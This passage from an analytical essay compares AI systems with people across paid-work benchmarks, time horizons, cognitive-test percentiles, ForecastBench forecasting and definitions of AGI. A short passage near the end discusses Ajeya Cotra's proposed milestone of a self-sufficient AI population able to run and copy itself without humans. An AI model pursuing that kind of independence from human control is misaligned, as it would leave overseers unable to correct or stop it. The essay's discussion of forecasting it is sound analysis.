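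This calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. The mean project price was $632.60 and the success rate was 15.8%, so if success didn't depend on price, an attempt would save about $100 of freelance work on average. An attempt that used the whole budget would cost more than that, though the Center set its budgets so that most attempts would finish below them.

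The formula also assumes that rejected work is worthless and that the expert can recognise bad work. In the MIT study, a score from 4 to 6 means an answer is useful after editing, so an AI can save time even when its work isn't acceptable as it stands. But a client who spent only a few minutes checking the fake bathroom picture might have accepted it.

### Do longer tasks defeat AI?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. Its researchers give an AI tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its success rate. The AI's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. A horizon of two hours means the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean the AI works for two hours, or that its work is as good as the median person's.

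METR's curve is steep. Models nearly always succeed on tasks much shorter than their horizon and nearly always fail on much longer ones. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their own data and found it much flatter. On their curve, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length succeeds on about 53% of tasks ten times as long.

They express this in log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Making a task ten times as long reduces the log-odds by 0.27. Take a model that succeeds on 60% of 1.5-hour tasks, which is a log-odds of 0.405. Its success rate falls to 50%, a log-odds of zero, when tasks are longer by a factor of

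$$10^{0.405/0.27} \approx 32,$$

so its time horizon is about 48 hours. By the same formula, the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time is just over one second. No one should take either number literally, but together they show that a time horizon tells us little when the curve is this flat. The model is moderately reliable on tasks of nearly every length and highly reliable on none.

The slope also determines how much success rates rise as the horizon grows. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task on which new models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. On their curve, doubling a task's length lowers a model's log-odds of success by only $0.27 \times \log_{10} 2$, or 0.08, which is about two percentage points. Four or five doublings a year therefore amount to the eight to ten points of annual improvement that they report. If a tenfold increase in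 length instead reduced the log-odds by 2, one doubling of the horizon would raise a 50% success rate to about 65%, and workers would see AI go from failing at a kind of task to doing it reliably within a year or so. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "crashing wave" and their own finding a "rising tide".

The slopes may differ partly because length means different things in different jobs. An hour of legal research and an hour of data entry aren't equally difficult, so combining many occupations could hide a steep decline within each. Mertens and colleagues checked this by fitting a separate curve to each family of occupations. In about half of the families, success fell significantly with length, but never steeply, and in the rest they found no clear relationship. Mixing occupations therefore can't be the whole explanation.

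Errors in the raters' estimates of how long each task takes could also matter, because random errors in such estimates make a fitted curve flatter than the real one. The screening by GPT-4 may have had a similar effect if it removed long tasks that AI would have failed. I think scoring is at least as important. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research and usually have a definite right answer, so one early mistake can ruin everything that follows, whereas a rater can accept a long memo with one weak paragraph. Mertens and colleagues offer a related interpretation of their model, in which the slope reflects how many steps of a task depend on earlier ones.

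The Remote Labor Index also found that success doesn't fall as projects get longer. This is weaker evidence for a flatter relationship than it appears, because models fail most of the projects at every length, so their success rate has little room to fall. For now, the steep decline in success with task length describes software tasks better than paid work in general.

### Newer models and newer tests

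OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval score, but they include other tests of professional work. On one of these, AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tables include no human score to compare these results with.

OpenAI has since made GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That improvement can't be added to GPT-5.5's 84.9%, because the tasks are different and a lead over GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

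Fable 5 still tops Scale Labs' leaderboard for the Remote Labor Index, with a score of 15.8%. Epoch AI, a research institute, also lists scores on its *Remote Labor Index* page, but it copies them from the developers' leaderboards, so they aren't an independent check. The best score more than tripled between the spring and July of 2026, so 15.8% is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could do.

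Epoch AI tested some of those models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the AI by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Unlike in GDPval, the AI had to find the relevant context itself. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% on the scoring rubric. This is a share of the available marks rather than a win rate, so an AI could earn 65% on every task without finishing any of them well enough to use.

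Hong later repeated the test with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks come from one small research organisation, so they don't represent paid work in general. But the test includes the newest models and requires them to work out what a task involves, and its result is closer to the Remote Labor Index's than to GDPval's.

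## Where do AI systems fall among people on cognitive tests and forecasts?

In psychological tests and forecasting contests, many people answer the same questions, so researchers can give an AI a percentile, which is the percentage of the human sample that scores lower than it does. The median person is at the 50th percentile. Studies of paid work have at most one human result for each task, so they can't show what share of workers an AI would outperform.

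A percentile doesn't depend on the units of the scores, and calculating it doesn't require a zero point such as the score from random play. But equal improvements in score don't produce equal improvements in percentile. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a rise from 100 to 107.5 moves a test-taker from the 50th percentile to the 69th, while a rise from 130 to 137.5 moves them only from about the 98th to the 99th. An AI whose score rises steadily will therefore seem to overtake most people quickly and then slow down near the top.

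Percentiles also become less informative once an AI beats everyone in the sample. If it outscores all 100 people in a random sample, as many as 3% of the population could still be better, because a sample of that size would include none of them about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100}$).

### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten percentiles, one for each mental faculty. The protocol has three steps:

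1. Test the AI system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
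3. Calculate an overall score on each faculty for every person and for the AI, and find the AI's percentile.

An AI system's developers should not have seen the tasks beforehand, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and include some that people find easy and AI finds hard. Each should isolate one faculty, which is difficult if the AI can use tools. If it can search the internet, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

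The third step leaves open how to combine the tasks within a faculty, which can change the percentile a lot. Suppose a faculty has four tasks, and the AI scores one standard deviation above the human mean on each, at the 84th percentile. If people's scores on the four tasks are independent, their averages have half the standard deviation of their single scores. The AI's average is then two standard deviations above the mean, at the 98th percentile. If the tasks instead have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the AI's average is at the 90th percentile. Averaging the four percentiles would give 84 in either case. The percentile of the average is higher because few people do well on every task, just as few exceed the median on all of ten abilities.

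The profiles that Burnell and colleagues show belong to hypothetical systems, and Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a percentile profile of any real one. When Burnell and colleagues announced the protocol in March 2026, Google also launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties that existing benchmarks cover worst: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) includes a task developed for the competition. Before each question, a model chooses whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit. A model that estimates its chances accurately should never answer directly when its estimate is below 25%.

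### Gaps on standard psychological tasks

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 standard psychological tasks into text, gave them to 54 open-weight models (models anyone can download), and compared their results with people's, but did not report percentiles. In one of the tasks, the Stroop task, the test-taker names a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different colour. When the word and the colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, and the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%.

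A single percentile for memory would combine tasks on which the models did much better than people with tasks on which they did much worse. When repeating lists of nine digits in their original order, the models averaged 75% and people averaged 33%. When repeating lists of only three digits in reverse order, the models averaged 61% and people averaged 96%.

Neither result measures memory alone, because the digits stayed in the models' input. The results are also weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026, because none of the 54 models had more than 141 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 51 of them answered without reasoning first. The human data came from separate studies, and no group of people did all 13 tasks. Such data would also be a problem for Google DeepMind's protocol, because giving each person an overall score on a faculty requires the same people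 to do all of its tasks, unless a statistical model estimates the missing scores.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, so a model can do well by making the same mistakes people make.

### A score of 57% that isn't a percentile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence derived from a century of test results, and scores each out of ten.

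| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 points, not that it outperforms 57% of adults. The tasks include calculus and keeping a musical beat, so many well-educated adults would probably score below 100%. GPT-5's percentile among them could be higher or lower than 57, and nobody can calculate it without giving the same tasks to a sample of people.

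The ten-point maximum for each ability stops a model from making up for poor memory with extraordinary mathematical ability. But a model that couldn't store new memories could still score 90% by getting full marks on the other nine abilities. Under Google DeepMind's protocol, that model's profile would show it below the median on a faculty.

The total also depends on the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues made equal to favour breadth. If storing long-term memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are both old models.

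### Calibrating questions to the world's population

Most benchmarks have no human results at all, and testing a representative sample on each would be expensive. Romero and colleagues therefore try to estimate how many people in the world could answer a given question. If a proportion $p$ of the world's population would succeed, the question's difficulty level is

$$L = -\log_B p.$$

With a base $B$ of 10, everyone can answer a question at level 0, 10% of people can answer one at level 1, and 1% can answer one at level 2, with the share falling tenfold at each further level. An AI's level on a capability would then show how rare its performance is among people, even on a benchmark that no person has taken.

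Romero and colleagues find $p$ by taking published results from school exams, reasoning tests and a large British health study, then asking a language model to extrapolate. In one question from PISA, an international school assessment, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace, and 19% of the 15-year-olds who took it succeeded. The researchers describe those pupils to the model and ask it what percentage of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health. An answer of 19% would put the question at level 0.7, and 5% would put it at level 1.3.

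In a check of the method, a language model received the success rate of one subgroup and estimated the rate among everyone who took the test, which was already known. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, five models' estimates were off by an average of 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, they barely helped. Their errors averaged 12.1 to 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 for copying the subgroup's rate. Three of the five models did worse than copying. All five also ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately, with correlations with the true success rates of 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 for copying. (The comparison is rough, because the averages may not cover exactly the same samples.)

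The errors varied by country. In a group that included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between estimated and true success rates was about 0.59. In another that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates were almost useless for telling which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues suggest that the method works when a population resembles the people in the models' training data. That is a serious weakness in a method meant to represent the whole world, because most people live outside English-speaking countries, and the resulting scale could treat questions that are easy in one culture as easy for everyone.

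Even a good result on these checks wouldn't validate the final step, since nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population. Estimates of worldwide success on the ICAR questions also vary between language models. DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates differed from the reference values by 17 points on average and Grok 3's by 34, so the two models' estimates must differ from each other by at least 17 points on average.

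The method is least reliable at the top of the scale, where questions test the rare abilities that would show whether an AI is beyond nearly everyone. An error of three percentage points hardly changes the level of a question that half of people can answer. But it is far too large to tell whether 1% or 0.1% of people can answer a harder one, and those shares are a whole level apart.

The original scales all assumed a base of 10, but the calibration produced estimated bases of about 17 for attention and 1.6 for comprehension. Each step up the attention scale therefore reduces the number of people able to succeed to about a seventeenth, while each step up the comprehension scale leaves more than half. After correcting for this, Romero and colleagues find that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in its other capabilities.

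Comparing AI with everyone in the world also lowers the human standard. Romero and colleagues point out that the world's population includes babies and people whose abilities have declined with age. An AI could therefore be well above the world median but below the median of Burnell and colleagues' educated adults.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) profiles six AI systems on a similar scale of 0 to 5. A question is at level 1 if most adults should be able to meet its demands, and at level 5 if only a small minority could. These proportions guided the designers' judgement and don't come from testing people, so the profiles don't yet show where the systems fall among people. Prunty and colleagues hope to profile human workers on the same scale, though that comparison wouldn't by itself show whether the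 profiles predict performance at work.

### Human experts on a scale built for AI

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. A closely related method, the Rosetta Stone, estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data, treating each group as another model.

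| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

By this measure, AI passed the average human in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The lab limits the claim to technical and scientific benchmarks, and says matching an expert on them doesn't mean a model can do the expert's job.

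The method assumes that one scale of difficulty fits both people and AI. A person who can solve an advanced chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question, but an AI that solves the first may fail the second. The lab therefore removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. When it put them back, the average human ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts, because researchers had tested ordinary people mainly on common-sense questions. These are easy for people but were rated difficult because AI struggled with them. The table's sensible order depends on leaving out the benchmarks that contradict it, so it can't count as evidence that a single scale works.

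The human data are also thin, with only two to four scores for most groups. The "top performer" is based on the best player of a geography test and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the lab's forecast that AI will reach this level by October 2027 is a forecast about matching two people. Skilled generalists scored 21.9% on a graduate science test with four options per question, below the 25% expected from guessing. People placed on a scale by such a score may have been unlucky or faced questions chosen to mislead non-experts.

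### Divergent thinking: above most people, below the best

Very large human samples avoid this problem and can show how the result differs between the middle and the top of the human range. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, for example, compared models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, the word test from the first section. To score each list of ten words, a program takes seven valid words, measures how differently each pair is used in a large body of text, and averages the 21 distances.

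GPT-4's average score was higher than 72% of human scores, but about 28,000 people in the sample scored at least as high. The top half of people had a higher average than every model, so the top tenth must have been further ahead. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth's average is at about the 96th percentile.

A high score on this word task is not the same as creativity, since picking nouns at random from a dictionary would probably score well too. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties partly because judging whether an unusual idea is any good is so subjective. Under executive functions, they include the flexibility to generate varied ideas, which is closer to what the task measures.

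### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

Forecasting has a clearer standard of success, because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of questions about the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Epoch AI describes two kinds of question. Market questions come from sites where people bet on or predict events, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Dataset questions are generated automatically from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

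The basic measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(p-o)^2.$$

Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty because forecasters may answer different questions. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.05 on questions where a typical forecaster would average 0.08, and another averages 0.10 on harder questions where a typical forecaster would average 0.15. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster has the worse raw score but beats the typical forecaster by more, 0.05 compared with 0.03.

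ForecastBench converts the result to a Brier Index, on which 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is completely wrong. These values, and the pairs of scores published for leading forecasters, fit the formula

$$100\,(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}).$$

### From the public to superforecasters

The benchmark's two human standards are the median forecast of members of the public and the median forecast of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

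The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that AI models overtook the median public forecast, which fell from second on the leaderboard, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd in a year. At that point, the best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with their 0.081 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

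In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* adds that many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the results fit a tie better than a win for AI. Standings can also change as more events are decided. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was by April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.

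On the tournament leaderboard at that time, the superforecasters still led clearly on market questions, scoring 80.3 to the best AI's 75.8. *The copier line*, a later analysis of market questions, puts an AI entry called Cassi slightly ahead, at 76.6 to the superforecasters' 75.6. The intervals around the underlying scores overlap almost completely, so this doesn't establish which is better. The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months because the reference point for the scale moved, while their adjusted score stayed the same.

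The same analysis shows that forecasters can score well without forecasting skill. They see the current market price for each market question, and copying it scores 70.9. The superforecasters scored 25.6 points above an uninformed guess, but less than five points above copying the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying, and none did significantly better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests.

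### Are the superforecasters a fair comparison?

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the newer AI systems have answered different ones. The comparison therefore depends on the difficulty adjustment, which becomes less reliable as the gap grows. Good Judgment objects that this is an extrapolation, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

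Some superforecasters also objected to the choice of questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports their argument that AI has an advantage on questions about weather, sport and finance because it can get and process more data. The objection matters if the aim is to measure judgement, but less to someone who just wants an accurate forecast.

Another objection came from a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's article, who pointed out that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd. Because crowds usually beat their members, an AI that ties with this forecast may be well ahead of the median superforecaster.

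Claims based on past events need more caution than those based on live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. The events had already happened when the system was tested, and it could search the web, so it may have found some of the answers online. Its makers also tested it on 64 live questions, but acknowledged that these were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

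### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus gives professionals and AI "bots" the same live questions, so comparing them requires no extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, so both sides have the benefit of a crowd. The bots trailed by 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.3 in spring 2026 and 0.3 in summer 2026. The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

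In the individual rankings, however, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best bot beat the other six and ranked above the median professional. A team of all 274 bots was 12.1 points behind the professionals, so most bots were much weaker than the best one.

In September 2026, an AI also won an open contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, Hindustan Times reported. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The win shows that an AI can beat a large field once, but the results of a single season depend a good deal on luck.

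These contests mostly test predictions of whether something will happen. People making decisions often need a conditional forecast instead, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on such questions. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than the average intelligent person.

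## Does beating the median human on sampled tasks show general capability?

By the autumn of 2026, the best AI systems had passed the median player on ARC-AGI-3's games and the public's median forecast on ForecastBench. Anyone who concludes from results like these that an AI is generally capable relies on four premises:

1. The sampled tasks represent the population they came from.
2. That population covers what "general" means.
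3. The median person is the right standard.
4. A middle score across the tasks, such as a median ratio above 1, is enough.

The best case that beating the median human shows general capability starts with how we judge people. If someone did better than most adults on several hundred varied and unfamiliar tasks, nearly everyone would call her generally capable, even after learning that she can't sing or read a map. Demanding more of an AI looks like a double standard. A broad sample also helps rule out narrow systems, since Deep Blue would lose to the median person at almost everything except chess. Drawing the tasks at random stops both enthusiasts and sceptics from picking the examples that suit them.

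Known gaps also tend to close. When researchers built GPQA, a graduate-level science test, in 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that models passed the experts within about a year. A weakness that critics point to now may soon be gone.

### What if the sample came from everything?

Researchers can satisfy the first premise by sampling at random and keeping the tasks secret. The second is harder to satisfy because nearly all comparisons so far leave out physical work. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, but at 89.4% of the tasks in one simulated set. Many researchers restrict "general" to tasks that don't need a body, which is reasonable if they restrict their conclusion in the same way.

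Sampling from every task a computer can generate, as universal intelligence does in theory, might avoid such gaps. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried a practical version of this in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011). A computer generated small worlds made of connected cells. Two objects moved around each world in a regular pattern, one leaving rewards and the other penalties, and the player had to work out the pattern and collect the rewards.

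The players were a Q-learning program and a small group of people from a university. Q-learning, a simple method from the 1980s, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation and adjusts the entry after every reward. The program scored about as well as the people, but it was clearly not as generally capable as a university researcher, since it couldn't have read the instructions.

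The researchers took the result as evidence against the test. One explanation they gave is that randomly generated worlds almost never contain other minds, while human intelligence developed largely for dealing with other people. They proposed drawing tasks instead from worlds populated by agents that had already done well in earlier worlds. In 2012, some of them tried competitive and cooperative versions and concluded that such tests could rank systems of the same kind, but that nobody yet knew how to place people and machines correctly on one scale.

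The result has other possible explanations. Each exercise started from nothing, so people got little benefit from transferring knowledge between situations, which is one of the things they do best. The abstract display may also have kept them from showing some of their ability, whereas the program received the cells and rewards in a form it could use directly.

All of these replies are plausible, but they rely on a view about capability that didn't come from the test. We reject the test because it ranked Q-learning level with people, so we must already have had a view about which was more capable. If a sample from a very broad population of tasks can give an answer that everyone rejects, formally satisfying the first two premises isn't enough. The population also has to contain the kinds of task that make general capability worth having, and somebody has to decide what those are.

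### Rival standards

The third premise makes the median person the standard. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, also uses percentiles, but of people who have the relevant skill. It would compare an AI's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The AI would therefore get no credit for outperforming people who never learned the task.

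Morris and colleagues' scale has five levels above "no AI". An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system can reach each level either at one narrow task or across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI. Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on *most* tasks, so they replace the third premise with a stricter one but keep the fourth.

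OpenAI's definition of AGI, as quoted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also contains the word "most": "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It has the advantage of being about real work, and "highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs someone to supervise every step. But it is unclear whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. The same model can also look close to this standard on one sample of paid work and far from it on another, as GPT-5.5 did on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

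François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, would instead ask whether people can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He would say AGI has arrived once they can't. Chollet has long argued that a high benchmark score shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, and that intelligence is better measured by how efficiently a system learns something new. People, for example, learn language from far less data than language models do. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

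His standard doesn't require task weights or an average. One persistent kind of failure is enough to show that an AI hasn't met it. Evidence that an AI has met it can never be as good, because people might have stopped thinking of the right tasks. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to find such tasks, but six months after its release GPT-6 Astra had a near-perfect score with the adapter made for OpenAI's models. OpenAI is careful to describe that result as effectively human parity "on the benchmark", which leaves open whether people could invent another set of games on which the AI would again score near zero.

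Under Chollet's standard, AI lacks general intelligence as long as people can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. If the standard were reversed, people would not be generally intelligent and never would be, because it is trivial to devise tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, such as multiplying two twelve-digit numbers in a second. The standard therefore measures whether AI covers the range of things that people find easy, which is useful to know but is not a neutral measure of generality.

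### Is the bar too high?

A common objection to definitions of AGI is that most people would fail them. If an AI must be able to do anything that any human can do, it has to match the best mathematician, the best novelist and the best negotiator, which no person does. Such a definition is flawed because it excludes every known example of general intelligence. It can also mislead the public, who hear that "human-level" AI is decades away when all it lacks is the ability of the most exceptional people.

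Defenders of the high bar reply that science and industry depend on what specialists can do, so an AI limited to the abilities of an average adult wouldn't have the consequences that made people care about AGI. Each side is partly right, because they use the term for different purposes. A definition of general intelligence has to include ordinary people, but a milestone for when AI could run a research laboratory can exclude them.

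The objection also gives less support to the fourth premise than it seems to. Ordinary people fail at most skilled work, but they are fairly reliable at basic tasks. Nearly every adult can follow a conversation, remember this morning and notice that a cup has fallen off the table. Someone could agree that the standard should be low enough for ordinary people to meet and still require an AI to meet it on all of these basic tasks, not just on more than half of a sample.

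At the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI taking control from people, disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, the publication she edits. One of her reasons was that the model couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine. But she thinks arguing about the term is a distraction, because phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" let people with completely different expectations appear to agree.

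She would rather name separate milestones for separate purposes, and she proposes a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep themselves running and copy themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to maintain power stations, operate robots, mine quartz and manufacture chips. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She likes this milestone because many people who say that we already have AGI would find that forecast absurd, which makes the real disagreement clear.

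Cotra's milestone requires no task sample or human reference group. It depends on both what AI can do and whether people deploy it throughout industry, so an AI could have all the necessary abilities and still not reach the milestone because nobody had built the robots. Cotra accepts this because she expects companies to automate quickly once they can. The milestone doesn't help an employer choose software, and it would come too late to serve as a warning. She acknowledges this and adds that nobody should wait for it before taking precautions. But the general advice is sound, because a claim such as "this system can run a small shop unaided for a year" is much easier to check than a claim of general capability.

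### A mathematician that can't tell the time

The fourth premise matters more because an AI's scores vary across tasks. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Stanford HAI contrasts this with ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces, on which the best model in its comparison was right 50.6% of the time and people were right about 90% of the time.

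That figure is already out of date. ClockBench has 180 specially drawn clocks, with Roman or Arabic numerals and faces in different orientations. When it appeared in September 2025, the best of 11 models read 13.3% of them correctly, compared with 89.1% for a group of five people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score on the leaderboard, 66.7%, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). The human score was then 90.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol is older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may well be smaller by now.

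The size of the mistakes matters as well as their number. At launch, the median error in reading a clock was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. People who misread a clock are usually still close enough for everyday purposes, such as catching a train.

It isn't obvious what the improvement means for the argument. Someone who accepts the argument can say that clocks were one more temporary weakness. Illingworth suggests instead that the gap closed once somebody turned clock reading into a benchmark, because clock faces have right answers and anyone can generate labelled examples. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) notes that training on targeted data improves clock reading, and cites a study of whether models learn to tell the time or only which patterns usually go with which hand positions. If developers fix weaknesses one at a time after a test exposes them, improvement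 on a well-known weakness is poor evidence about weaknesses that nobody has tested.

Drawing clocks is a separate problem. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) describes a bias in image generators towards clocks that show ten past ten. Changing the prompt only partly corrects this bias.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave models and 11 people the same memory test, a game in which tokens are hidden in boxes. The player opens one box at a time and should avoid boxes that can't contain a token. A perfect score is 1. People averaged 0.96 on an easy version with pictures and 0.88 on a hard one. They had to remember their earlier moves, while the models didn't because their input included every earlier move.

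Even so, several models scored close to zero on the hard version. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 with pictures and a text description, although the text added no information about the state of the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy version, with large differences between three identical runs. With text alone, the best models matched or beat the people. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering where the tokens were, while models have trouble using information they already have. These models are from 2025, and later ones may do better, but the example shows that we can infer little about an AI from its "memory" score unless we know how the task was presented.

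### Why task success need not add up to a job

A median across tasks treats the tasks as separate. In a job, many of them depend on each other. If a project has ten necessary steps, and an AI has an 80% chance of getting each one right independently of the others, the chance that it gets all ten right is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

Failures usually cluster, which helps. Some projects are hard throughout and others easy throughout. If the chance of success at each step is 95% in half of the projects and 65% in the other half, it still averages 80%, but the AI now completes about 31% of the projects:

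$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.95^{10} + 0.65^{10}\right) \approx 0.31.$$

In the extreme case, where an AI gets either every step of a project right or every step wrong, it completes 80% of projects. Checking its work also helps an AI finish more of them. If it always notices a failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, its success rate rises from 80% to 96% per step and from 11% to about 66% per project.

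The same arithmetic applies to people, so it doesn't by itself show that AI is worse at whole jobs. But uneven capability can make it worse. Suppose a person succeeds at each of ten steps 85% of the time, while an AI succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the tenth only 10% of the time. The AI is better at nine of the steps, the median ratio of its success rate to the person's is 1.16, and its average success rate is 90%. If the steps are independent, though, the AI finishes only 9% of projects that require all ten ($0.99^9 \times 0.1$), while the person finishes 20% ($0.85^{10}$).

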